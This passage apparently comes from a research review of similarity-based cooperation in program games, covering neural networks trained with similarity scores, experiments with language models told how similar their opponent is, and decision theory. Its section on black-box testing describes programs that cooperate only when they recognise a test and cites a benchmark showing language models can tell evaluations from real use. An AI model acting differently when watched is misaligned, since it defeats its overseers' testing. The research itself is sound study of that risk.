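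Principal 2 benefits from having the less reliable information. Policy 2 sometimes defects because of noise, and the score doesn't count this as a difference between the policies. Principal 1 can't respond by making policy 1 defect as often, since any change to policy 1 would cause a real alarm. Principal 1 also can't gain by copying policy 2, because the policies are already identical.

If both principals instead raised the threshold to 0.95, the policies would ignore false alarms but still react to real differences, and each principal would get 3. This is also a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. Principal 1 prefers it, but principal 2 prefers the first equilibrium, so unequal information brings back the conflict over which one to choose.

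The score can also treat the two principals' policies asymmetrically. Consider a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with two ways to cooperate, where a generous player gives the other 3 and a less generous one gives 2. A player who defects still gets 1 from doing so. Here the score can detect a switch to defection when principal 2's policy is the generous one, but not when principal 1's is. Two generous policies would give each principal 3, but principal 2 could defect undetected and get 4. In the only Pareto-optimal equilibrium in which each principal submits a single policy, principal 1's policy is less generous and principal 2's is generous, so principal 1 gets 3 and principal 2 gets 2.

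The last counterexample concerns high scores. Each player can do nothing, take (gain 1 and make the other player lose 2), or punish (lose 1 and make the other player lose 5). The score is 1 if the two policies have no possible action in common and 0 otherwise. Principal 1 submits a policy that takes if the score is 1 and punishes if it is 0. Principal 2's best reply is a policy that always does nothing, since any policy that might take or punish would overlap with principal 1's and trigger the punishment. Principal 1 gets 1 and principal 2 gets −2. If principal 2 copied principal 1's policy, both would punish and get −6. A high score is very informative here, because only an opponent that always does nothing can produce it against principal 1's policy.

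### Games the theorem doesn't cover

In the AXRP interview, Filan finds the theorem's conditions on the score relatively weak, while Oesterheld describes the conditions on the game and the score as quite strong. The conditions on the score seem reasonable for any similarity measure. The requirement that payoffs be additive is much stronger, since it excludes even the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An exact-copy test still leads to equal payoffs in that game, because identical policies act alike, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a less strict score.

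In the additive Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a score that meets the conditions resolves the dispute over who gets 3.5, because every equilibrium gives the principals equal payoffs. They therefore agree on which equilibrium is best, but they still have to coordinate on suitable policies and avoid mutual defection. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* leaves for future work whether anything similar holds more widely. In games where the players have different roles, it isn't clear what it would mean for one player's policy to be a copy of the other's.

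Chicken and games like it need another way to handle conflicting preferences. One approach is to return to full transparency. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that read each other's code and can renegotiate, replacing an outcome that both principals would regret with one that is better for both. Principals who use such programs can guarantee themselves certain minimum payoffs without first agreeing on a particular improvement. A policy that receives only a similarity score has much less information, and the score may not show which outcome the other side was aiming for.

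## Neural networks trained with a similarity score

The theorems show that a suitable score can support cooperation, but not that a learning algorithm would find the policies needed. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma would be an easy test because cooperating takes a single move, so *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* trains neural networks on a version in which they must learn how to cooperate and how to defect.

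### Cooperating as a skill

In the *high-dimensional Prisoner's Dilemma*, an action is a function that turns ten numbers into three. One function, f_C, counts as cooperating and another, f_D, counts as defecting. Each output of f_C is the sine of the sum of a randomly chosen subset of the inputs. The function f_D is built the same way, with a separate random draw.

A player can choose any function. The payoffs depend on how close it comes to f_C and f_D, averaged over 50 fixed sets of inputs. If the distance between f_C and f_D counts as 1, player i receives

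uᵢ = −(distance from i's function to f_D) − G × (distance from the other player's function to f_C).

The experiments use G = 5. Two players get −1 each if they both choose f_C and −5 each if they both choose f_D. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −6. Adding 6 to every payoff gives the usual table. A function halfway between f_C and f_D counts as half cooperation, and two players who both choose it get −3 each. A player can also choose a function far from both f_C and f_D, which is bad for both players.

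Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this base game. The networks act once and know nothing about each other except a similarity score, so any cooperation that survives training must come from the score. In many of the complex social dilemmas in multi-agent learning, agents can cooperate without a score, usually because they play repeatedly and can reciprocate.

Each network takes eleven numbers as input: the score and the ten inputs to the function. To calculate the score, a program runs both networks on 50 test cases, each combining one of the 50 sets of inputs with a hypothetical score between 0 and 0.2. It averages the distance between the two networks' outputs, then adds separate noise between 0 and 0.1 for each network. A low score means the networks are similar, both in what they do and in how they react to different scores.

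Each network has 8,964 parameters, according to the paper. Under full transparency, each would have to interpret all of the other's parameters, but here it receives only a similarity score, which is a single number.

### Why a random start leads to defection

The networks learn by *alternating best-response training*. Network 1 adjusts its weights to raise its own payoff while network 2 stays fixed, and then they swap roles. Each network gets 1,000 small steps per turn, and the procedure discards any step that would lower the payoff. A run lasts 1,000 turns.

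Like Hutter's simple learners, each network treats its opponent as fixed. But its payoff calculation includes how a change to itself affects the similarity score, and how the score affects the opponent's behavior. A learner whose opponent punished dissimilarity would therefore find that defecting lowered its payoff.

A network with random weights doesn't usefully punish dissimilarity. With G = 5, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other network responds to a cut in cooperation with a cut at least one fifth as large. A random network's output may change with the score, but there is no reason to expect it to move from f_C towards f_D, so the best response is to defect. Once both networks defect, neither would gain from learning f_C, let alone from learning to produce it only at low scores.

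A learner does best by cooperating with similar policies and defecting against different ones if its opponent does the same, but it has no reason to adopt this policy first. The paper calls this a bootstrapping problem.

In 26 control runs from random starts, the average payoff was −5.257, and in every run at least one player got less than −5. Perfect mutual defection would give exactly −5, so the shortfall probably comes from networks that reproduce f_D imperfectly. A network that misses f_D by 0.04 lowers its own payoff by 0.04 and can lower its opponent's by 5 × 0.04 = 0.2.

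### Practising on copies and random networks

The paper's remedy is a short round of pretraining called CCDR, for "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random". Each network goes through it separately:

1. Start with random weights.
2. Calculate the network's payoff against an exact copy of itself, with no noise in the score. The score is then 0, and any change to the network also changes the copy.
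3. Generate 100 networks with random weights and calculate the average payoff against them.
4. Add the two payoffs and adjust the weights to increase the total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network has made 100 adjustments.

These steps include no instruction to cooperate. Against a copy, moving from f_D to f_C loses the network 1 but gains it 5, because the copy moves too, so the network learns to cooperate at a score of 0. Against random networks, scores are high and cooperation brings no reward, so the network learns to defect at high scores.

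Pretraining doesn't specify what to do at the scores in between. A network's output changes gradually with its input, so at those scores the network tends to shift gradually from f_C towards f_D. Pretraining produced this general shape in all 28 runs that the paper reports, and the shift provides the punishment that random networks lack.

 Pretraining takes about 30 seconds per network on a laptop from 2020, while the best-response training that follows takes about three hours.

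### How much cooperation survived

Immediately after pretraining, the two networks in a pair cooperated almost fully. They then trained against each other in the same way as the control networks:

| | Runs | Runs ending in partial cooperation | Average payoff | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 26 | 0 | −5.257 | 0.20 |
| After pretraining | 28 | 26 | −2.77 | 1.19 |

The average payoff, including the two failed runs, was −2.77, which is 56% of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation. But results varied widely, and the lowest payoff in a successful run was −4.854, hardly better than mutual defection.

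The two players' final payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average. This fits the theorem that the best equilibrium gives both principals equal payoffs, but the theorem covers threshold policies and doesn't apply to equilibria that are worse for both players than some other equilibrium. The networks may instead have reached similar payoffs because they had the same pretraining.

To check whether the final pairs were in equilibrium, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each network's weights and tested whether any raised its payoff. In 25 of the 26 successful runs, none did. In the other run, three changes to one network helped. If a network's payoff can still rise in some direction, about half of all small random changes should raise it, and roughly half did when the researchers ran the same test immediately after pretraining. The final networks were therefore very close to a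 local optimum, but the test can't rule out that a very different network would do better.

### How steep the response has to be

The earlier example with curves suggests how steep this shift has to be. There, the probability of cooperating fell in a straight line from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at a score of 1, and cooperation needed a G of at least 3. An appendix to the paper generalizes this example to a line that reaches zero at a score of a, noise that runs from 0 to ε, where ε < a, and a score that averages the distance between the two curves from 0 to K.

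If a principal switches to a curve at an average distance of Δ, the other policy's cooperation falls by Δ/a, and that of the principal's own policy falls by up to Δ/a + ΔK/ε.

By the x/G condition, small deviations of this kind don't pay if

G ≥ 1 + aK/ε.

The earlier example had a = 1, K = 1 and ε = 1/2. With G = 5 instead of 3, a can be as high as 2. At a = 2, the line is less steep, so noise causes less accidental defection, and two copies cooperate 87.5% of the time instead of 75%. A flatter line would not punish deviations enough.

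The pretrained networks respond to the score in roughly this way. This doesn't independently confirm the analysis, because pretraining directly trains both ends of the curve and the researchers used the analysis when choosing their training settings. The method can fail if pretraining leaves a network responding too weakly to small differences. Pretraining teaches the network to cooperate at a score of 0 and to defect at the scores that random networks produce, which may be much higher than the scores between two trained networks. The researchers suspect that this failure sometimes happens, leaving networks that cooperate with opponents that are too dissimilar.

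### Opponent shaping with a score

LOLA, in which each learner anticipates how its own changes will affect the other's learning, produced cooperation in Hutter's experiments without pretraining. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* tests LOLA in 128 configurations, combining eight learning rates, eight values for the step size a learner expects its opponent to take, and two versions of the algorithm. Each configuration had five runs of 30,000 steps from random starts, followed by best-response training to see whether any cooperation lasted.

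Only six configurations ended the LOLA phase with partial cooperation in at least three of their five runs. The researchers then ran each of these another 20 times. Of the 120 new runs, 41 ended the LOLA phase with partial cooperation, and only 22 of those had maintained it over the last 5,000 steps.

Two configurations produced partial cooperation after best-response training in at least three of their five runs. Of 40 further runs with these settings, 25 succeeded, but with an average payoff of only about −4.3.

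Success often depended on the random initialization. In one of the clearest successes, the networks learned to cooperate and kept most of that cooperation through best-response training, but the other four runs with the same settings failed. Payoffs often jumped sharply from one step to the next, and training with LOLA could also undo cooperation the networks had learned.

The successful networks resembled the pretrained ones at low scores. At high scores, they usually chose functions far from both f_C and f_D instead of defecting properly, probably because they had never trained against random opponents.

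### Limits of the experiment

Pretraining is much more reliable than LOLA, but much of the cooperation it creates disappears early in best-response training. Pretraining gives the networks a starting point from which some cooperation survives, but it does not directly train them to form an equilibrium.

Random networks are also poor stand-ins for skilled opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this does little harm, since defecting is the best reply to any opponent that doesn't react. In other games, training against random networks can teach a bad strategy. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them nothing, and the cheaper shop gets the customer. Against a shop that picks a random price between $0 and $10, the best price is $5, but a rational competitor would charge slightly less and take the customer. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a network that has learned to distinguish copies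 from random networks may not be able to distinguish a cooperative trained opponent from an uncooperative one.

The experimenters also supply the score, and they calculate it from the same 50 sets of inputs that determine the payoffs. A network therefore has little opportunity to appear similar in the test cases and behave differently in the game. Training uses the opponent's actual weights to calculate how each change would affect the payoff, while the finished networks get only the score as information about each other. The results show that networks can learn cooperative equilibria under these conditions, but principals who couldn't inspect each other's networks during training would face a harder problem.

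*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, and its networks are tiny by current standards. No later experiments seem to have trained networks to use a supplied similarity score. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gives existing language models similarity scores without training them further.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents without a similarity score, against a diverse mix of other players instead of random networks. The agents learned to adapt to their current partner's behavior during an interaction, which the networks with a similarity score could not do, and this led to cooperation.

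*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that infer for themselves how similar their partner is. In simple social dilemmas, the agents consistently ended up cooperating. The explanation draws on a theory from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), in which an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. If such an agent believes its partner is similar, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the partner will cooperate too, as in Rapoport's argument.

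## Language models told how similar they are

The networks in the last experiment needed special training before a similarity score could make them cooperate, but a language model can read a sentence about similarity and decide how to respond. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models this way: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and GPT-4o, an older model from 2024. The list leaves out the most expensive models of the time because of their cost.

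The prompt gave each model the rules of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 2 and an instruction to maximise its own points. It also stated that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to the model's own and that the other agent had the same information. The prompt defined similarity as how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. The model answered with a probability for each action. The researchers took ten samples at each score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. At this stage they made up the scores rather than measuring them.

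When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models (Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemma and Qwen) went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o randomised throughout and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

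The researchers also used another language model to sort the written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every score, while maximising the total payoff hardly appeared. The argument that players in the same position will decide alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses. So the models that cooperated mostly presented cooperation as the way to maximise their own payoff.

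### Should one cooperate with a near-copy?

In a 1985 book, Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning, which is close to Rapoport's, *superrationality*. It fits *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an action by how well things are likely to go given that one takes it. *Causal decision theory*, which the philosopher David Lewis defended, considers only what the action causes.

Suppose G = 3 and Rose is so like Bill that, whatever he chooses, there is a 95% chance that she chooses the same. The evidential and causal views agree on these facts but use different probabilities for Rose's choice. On the evidential view, the probability depends on what Bill chooses. He expects 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 from cooperating and 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 from defecting, so he should cooperate. On the causal view, Rose cooperates with some probability p that nothing Bill does now can change. He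 expects 3p from cooperating and 3p + 1 from defecting, so he should defect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious". If Bill cooperates, his twin Rose probably does too, which is good news for him, but his choice has no effect on hers.

Evidential decision theorists can argue that their theory gets better results, since two near-copies who both reason evidentially will probably get 3 each, while two who reason causally will probably get 1 each. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) discusses this argument in the form of the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene denies that it vindicates evidential decision theory, because the success doesn't carry over to other kinds of problem.

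A well-known objection to evidential decision theory involves correlations that have nothing to do with the decision. If a gene caused both heart attacks and late waking, getting up early would be good news about one's genes, but setting an alarm to do so wouldn't prevent a heart attack. Evidential decision theorists reply that people who already know how sleepy they feel learn nothing more about their genes by getting up. This reply still leaves a reason to cooperate with a near-copy, because there the correlation comes from the reasoning itself.

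The dispute has more practical importance for AI agents than for people, because two AI agents may run the same decision-making software. It seems strange for such an agent to treat the other's choice as independent of its own when both come from the same calculation. This argument is strongest for exact copies and much weaker for two agents that gave the same answers to 95% of some questions.

Both kinds of reasoning appear in the models' responses. At a similarity score of 100%, GPT 5.4 mini worked through the dominance argument and concluded that both players would defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same, reasoning that a perfectly similar agent would also notice that defection was dominant. More capable models may be more inclined towards evidential reasoning, since *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which linked greater capability to more favourable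 attitudes towards evidential decision theory.

### Similarity equilibrium

The paper's similarity equilibrium, which came up earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, applies the evidential argument to any symmetric game. Suppose both players use the strategy s, and one considers switching to s′. That player expects the other to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise to stay with s. The pair (s, s) is a *b-similarity equilibrium* if, for every s′,

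u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s),

where u is the player's payoff, with their own strategy written first. If b = 0, the other player never follows, and this is the ordinary condition for a Nash equilibrium. If b = 1, the other player always follows, so the only question is which strategy is best when both use it.

In the base game, this gives a threshold of 1/G, because a player who raises their probability of cooperating by x loses x and expects to gain G·b·x. For G = 3, cooperation therefore needs a similarity of at least one third. At exactly 1/G, every probability of cooperating is an equilibrium.

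This is the x/G condition again, with y = bx. In a program meta game, y is the other program's actual reaction. Here, y is what a player infers about the other player from their own choice, and a causal decision theorist would set it to zero.

Unlike Nash equilibria, these equilibria don't always exist. For example, suppose two sellers each choose a whole-number price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. If not, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Undercutting a shared price above 2 by 1 raises a seller's expected payoff if b is below 1/2. At a shared price of 2, neither seller can undercut, but switching to 5 has an expected payoff of 5b, which is more than 2 if b is above 2/5. So for b between 2/5 and 1/2, no shared price is stable, and randomising doesn't produce an equilibrium either.

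### Where the models switched

The experiment used G = 2, so the theory predicts a switch from defecting to cooperating at a score of 50%. Several responses contain this calculation. At a score of 40%, for example, Qwen calculated its payoffs as if the other agent would copy its choice with probability 0.4 and otherwise defect. Cooperating was then worth 0.8 and defecting 1, so Qwen defected. It also calculated that the switch should come at 50%. When the researchers raised Gemini's reasoning effort to the highest setting, it switched sharply at that point.

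The models also responded to G in the right direction. The predicted threshold is 20% for G = 5 and 10% for G = 10, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the similarity score reached some level between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the predicted threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' behavior.

Still, at G = 2 the six models reached full cooperation only at higher similarity scores than the theory predicts. This may be partly because a model doesn't reason the same way every time. At a score of 60%, Gemma calculated in some responses that cooperating was worth slightly more, and in others it relied on the dominance argument.

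The percentage is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify what the other agent does when it fails to match. Most responses that did the calculation assumed that it would defect, but a few assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever the model did. Cooperating is then worth Gb and defecting is worth b + (1 − b)(G + 1), so cooperation needs

b > (G + 1)/(2G),

which is 75% for G = 2. One of Claude Haiku 4.5's responses at a score of 80% fits this reading exactly. It valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4, and cooperated.

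### Wording and other games

Some models responded differently to "30% different" than to "70% similar", although the two mean the same thing. Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini behaved almost the same when the prompt described differences instead of similarities, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

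Cooperation was harder to sustain in groups. In a three-player game, each player could keep 1 unit or contribute it, and every contribution gave each of the three players half a unit. Only Gemini cooperated at high rates, and it did so at similarity scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never cooperated.

In the three-player game, a contributor loses half a unit on balance, and each of the other two players returns half a unit with probability b. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if b is above 1/2, the same threshold as in the two-player game. The paper suggests that a similarity of 50% with each of the other two leaves only a 25% chance that both follow. A contributor doesn't need both to follow, so if the models did reason about the 25%, they were making a mistake.

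Low scores mattered more in two games where players can cooperate without a similarity score. In the Stag Hunt, hunting a stag pays well only if both players do it, while hunting a hare is safe. The models usually hunted the stag unless the score was low. In Chicken, almost any positive score made most models swerve more often. Gemma always went straight at 0%, so two copies of Gemma both given that score would crash. It apparently did so on the assumption that a completely different opponent would swerve.

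### Similar decisions or the same name

A model might cooperate because it expects the other agent to decide as it does, or because it favours its own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel separated these motives in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. When the other agent's decisions were correlated with their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. Their apparent loyalty to copies therefore came from an inference about how the other agent would decide.

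This may explain why a name alone has such erratic effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each could contribute up to 10 points per round to a common pool. The pool grew by 60% and the players split it equally, so for each point contributed, the giver lost 0.2 points and the other player gained 0.8, four times as much (G = 4). They told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

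Being told that they were playing a copy of themselves made most of the models contribute more if their instructions were to maximise their own payoff, and less if their instructions were to prioritise the common good, by up to about 4 points per round. With reworded prompts and no reminders of who the opponent was, the differences shrank, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly contributed less when told they were playing a copy, whatever their instructions. When four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played together with cooperative instructions, knowing that they were copies made them contribute more. Long and Teplica couldn't explain the pattern with confidence, and because the game was repeated, ordinary reciprocity could also have affected the results.

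### Scores that carry no information

In practice, a similarity score has to be based on something, so *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* repeated the main experiment with prompts that named a benchmark as the source of the score. Seven of the benchmarks were already published, and they ranged from expert-level exam questions and moral dilemmas to a questionnaire about job preferences. An eighth was made from the similarity experiment itself. The experiment also included two controls, in which an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, regardless of what the agent wrote.

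The prompts described the benchmark and urged the model to think hard about its relevance, but the source of the similarity score barely affected cooperation, though Claude Haiku 4.5 became more consistent and now cooperated at high rates when the score was 60% or higher. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from coin tosses or dice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, yet when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People can be just as irrational, and the paper cites a study in which they were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

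A similarity score can therefore lead a model to cooperate without giving it any reason to, so a model's willingness to cooperate is not evidence that the score is reliable.

Even a truthfully reported score may be a poor estimate of b. On most benchmarks, the score is the share of matching answers. On a set of moral questions with two options each, models answering at random would agree about 49% of the time. With G = 2, that nearly reaches the threshold for cooperation, even though the models' answers are unrelated. The prompts include this chance level, but the score isn't corrected for it.

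Easy questions cause a similar problem. One item asks whether a surgeon should follow procedures or make a critical mistake. Almost any two models will agree on the answer, so their agreement is not evidence that they will make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Scores from real answers

The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for five of the models and had them play each other. They based the scores on 150 questions from each of four benchmarks: MoralChoice, the personality test TRAIT, a set of decision-theory problems, and the very hard academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They also had each model judge how similar another model was to it after reading that model's answers, its reasoning, or both. The judging model didn't see its own answers or know that it would be shown its rating in a game.

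The average payoffs were as follows, where universal defection would give 1 and universal cooperation 2:

| Benchmark | Matching answers | Judged from answers | Judged from reasoning | Judged from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| TRAIT | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| Decision-theory problems | 1.43 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.57 | 1.62 |

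On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' answers matched so rarely that the models almost always defected based on the calculated score. But when they read each other's reasoning, they judged themselves similar and often cooperated. Their similarity ratings depended more on which model was judging than on the benchmark or the model being judged, which suggests that the ratings partly reflect how generous the judge is. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde concludes that the models tend to overestimate their similarity.

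The paper compares these results with those of Tewolde and colleagues, who tested other ways of getting language models to cooperate. Players could make contracts with payments that depended on their actions, or delegate to a mediator whose action depended on who else had delegated. They could also play repeatedly with the same partner, or with changing partners who saw their record. Each figure below is a share of the gain from universal cooperation:

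| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Average of four games |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 84% | 80% |
| Mediation | 83% | 70% |
| Repetition | 77% | 59% |
| Similarity, from MoralChoice or TRAIT answers | 71–73% | – |
| Reputation | 36–41% | 23–32% |
| No mechanism | 10% | 7% |

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* ranks its scores from MoralChoice and TRAIT answers second, just above mediation, but it compares a result from the Prisoner's Dilemma with averages over four games, three of which the models found harder. On the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, these scores rank fourth, behind repetition. The experiment's best result, 80% for ratings of TRAIT reasoning, would rank third. The two studies also used different models, so small differences between their results mean little.

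Meulemans and colleagues studied agents that infer similarity themselves instead of receiving a score. The agents use either the full history of their interactions with a partner or how both of them played against the same third parties. This is better evidence than a careers questionnaire because it comes from play. But it also gives an agent much more information about its partner than a percentage does, which makes it harder to tell whether the agent is reasoning from similarity or just predicting what its partner will do.

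### A stated number is not a diff value

A similarity score in a prompt works differently from the score that each policy receives in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. In a diff meta game, submitting a less cooperative policy changes the score, and the other policy reacts, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to submit a cooperative policy. The score in a deployed language model's prompt is already fixed, so if the model defects at a score of 90%, the other model still receives a score of 90%.

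The difference matters to a principal choosing which model to deploy. Suppose GPT 5.4 mini always defects, the other four models always cooperate, and each model plays once against every model, including a copy of itself. With G = 2, GPT 5.4 mini gets 3 against each of the four cooperators and 1 against its copy, an average of 2.6. Each of the others gets 2 in each of four games and 0 against GPT 5.4 mini, an average of 1.6. Every principal would rather deploy GPT 5.4 mini, so this cooperation is not an equilibrium among principals.

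The other side would get little warning from the benchmark scores. Except on Humanity's Last Exam, all the scores between the five models, including GPT 5.4 mini, were at least 62%.

The test made from the similarity experiment comes much closer to a diff function. It compares the models' answers about how they would play at every similarity score from 0% to 100%. A model that defects at every score would answer very differently from one that cooperates at high scores, so choosing the defector would lower the similarity score. The researchers named this test in their prompts, but they used only the other four benchmarks to calculate the scores for actual play. As with any benchmark, training could also be used to manipulate the score.

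## Cooperation at intermediate levels of transparency

Instead of a similarity score, a program might receive other partial information about its opponent, such as which company built it or how it behaved in some tests. Duclaux and colleagues cover such cases with the model mentioned earlier, in which each program receives a probability distribution over its possible opponents. They vary how informative this distribution is and look for the point at which cooperation becomes possible.

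### A belief in place of the source code

The principals choose from a finite list of programs. A *transparency map* τ assigns each program on the list a *belief*, which gives a probability to every program on the list. If principal 2 submits p₂, program 1 receives τ(p₂) and acts on it. Principal i's payoff is

Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) = uᵢ(p₁(τ(p₂)), p₂(τ(p₁))).

This is the program meta game, except that each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's source code. If τ always gives the true opponent a probability of 100%, each program's input identifies its opponent, and the model is the program meta game. If τ gives the same belief for every opponent, a program's input never changes, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action, as in the base game.

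The belief depends only on the opponent's program, whereas the diff value in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* depends on both policies. A principal who switches policies in a diff meta game can therefore change the number that each side receives, while switching programs here changes only the belief that the other program receives. A program can also use a belief that identifies a particular opponent, such as DefectBot, without comparing that opponent with itself.

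### Deviations that the other side can't see

Suppose two companies, A and B, each sell four programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one cooperates only with A's programs, and one cooperates only with B's. Each program receives only the name of the company that made its opponent.

Two principals could get 3 each by both buying A's program that cooperates only with A's programs. But, as with tags, either could get 4 by switching to A's program that always defects, because the switch wouldn't change the other program's input.

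Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if such a switch is always possible. For any program the player might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, there must be another program that takes that action on that belief and looks the same to the other side. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of equilibria in which nobody randomises are those of the base game. The proof is short:

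1. Take an equilibrium in which program 1 plays a₁ and program 2 plays a₂.
2. Let x be principal 1's best reply to a₂ in the base game. By assumption, some program plays x on the belief that program 1 receives and looks the same as program 1 to program 2.
3. If principal 1 switches to that program, program 2 receives the same belief and still plays a₂.
4. The switch can't raise principal 1's payoff, because the original pair was in equilibrium. So a₁ was already a best reply to a₂. The same argument applies to principal 2.

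In the Prisoner's Dilemma, undetectable deviations for just one player are enough to rule out cooperation. If principal 1 has them, program 1 must defect in any such equilibrium. Program 2 must then defect too, because cooperating would earn its principal 0, while submitting DefectBot guarantees at least 1.

The theorem extends the earlier argument about tags to any signal that leaves the opponent's behaviour open, however much information the signal carries. For example, if a thousand companies each sold the same range of programs, knowing which company sold the opponent's program would narrow down the opponent a great deal but still wouldn't support cooperation.

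### Tests that a program can recognise

Black-box testing is a practical case in which program 2 can't read program 1's code but can see how it behaves on a set of test inputs. Program 1 can defect on every other input without changing its test results. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters defection only if program 1 can't distinguish the real game from a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emissions mode.

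Passing many tests can be misleading evidence that a program is safe if the program can recognise the tests. A program that defects on a random 1% of inputs has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing 1,000 tests, but a program that cooperates only when it recognises a test will pass every time.

Recognition is rarely perfect, though, and the x/G condition gives an idea of how much that helps. Suppose program 1 defects whenever its input looks real, which happens with probability h in the real game and with probability f in each test. Program 2 runs N independent tests and cooperates only if program 1 cooperates in all of them. Principal 1 gains h from this strategy, while program 2's cooperation falls by 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. The strategy therefore doesn't pay if

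G × (1 − (1 − f)ᴺ) ≥ h.

With G = 3, h = 0.5 and f = 0.05, three tests are too few and four are enough. If f is zero, no number of tests is enough.

Language models can already tell tests from real use fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. A score of 0.89 is roughly what a detector would get if it recognised half of real interactions while mistaking 5% of tests for real ones. However, the study measures what models can do when asked, and a model might never use this ability to decide how to behave.

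### Eight programs under full transparency

For their main experiment, Duclaux and colleagues chose eight programs and worked out how each plays against every other, using the Lean formalisation. The payoffs are those of the usual table with G = 3, minus 1. (The figures below add the 1 back.) Four of the programs are familiar: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and its mirror image CupodBot. The other four run their opponent against simple programs:

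| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Do what the opponent does against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Do the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperate if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |

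Under full transparency, this game has 21 *extreme equilibria*, the corner points that can be mixed to produce all the others. In 16 of them both sides always cooperate, in four both always defect, and in the remaining one both cooperate 11 times in 18, for an expected payoff of 2.5 each.

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. For example, a principal can choose CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. DefectBot earns 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against DupocBot, for an average of 3. Mutual cooperation also earns 3, so defecting brings no gain, but it would if DupocBot were any less likely. If the principal also uses TitForTatBot, a probability of 1/9 for DupocBot can be enough, because TitForTatBot also defects against DefectBot. TitForTatBot can't replace DupocBot entirely, because OBot exploits it. OBot cooperates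 with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot, but OBot defects against TitForTatBot.

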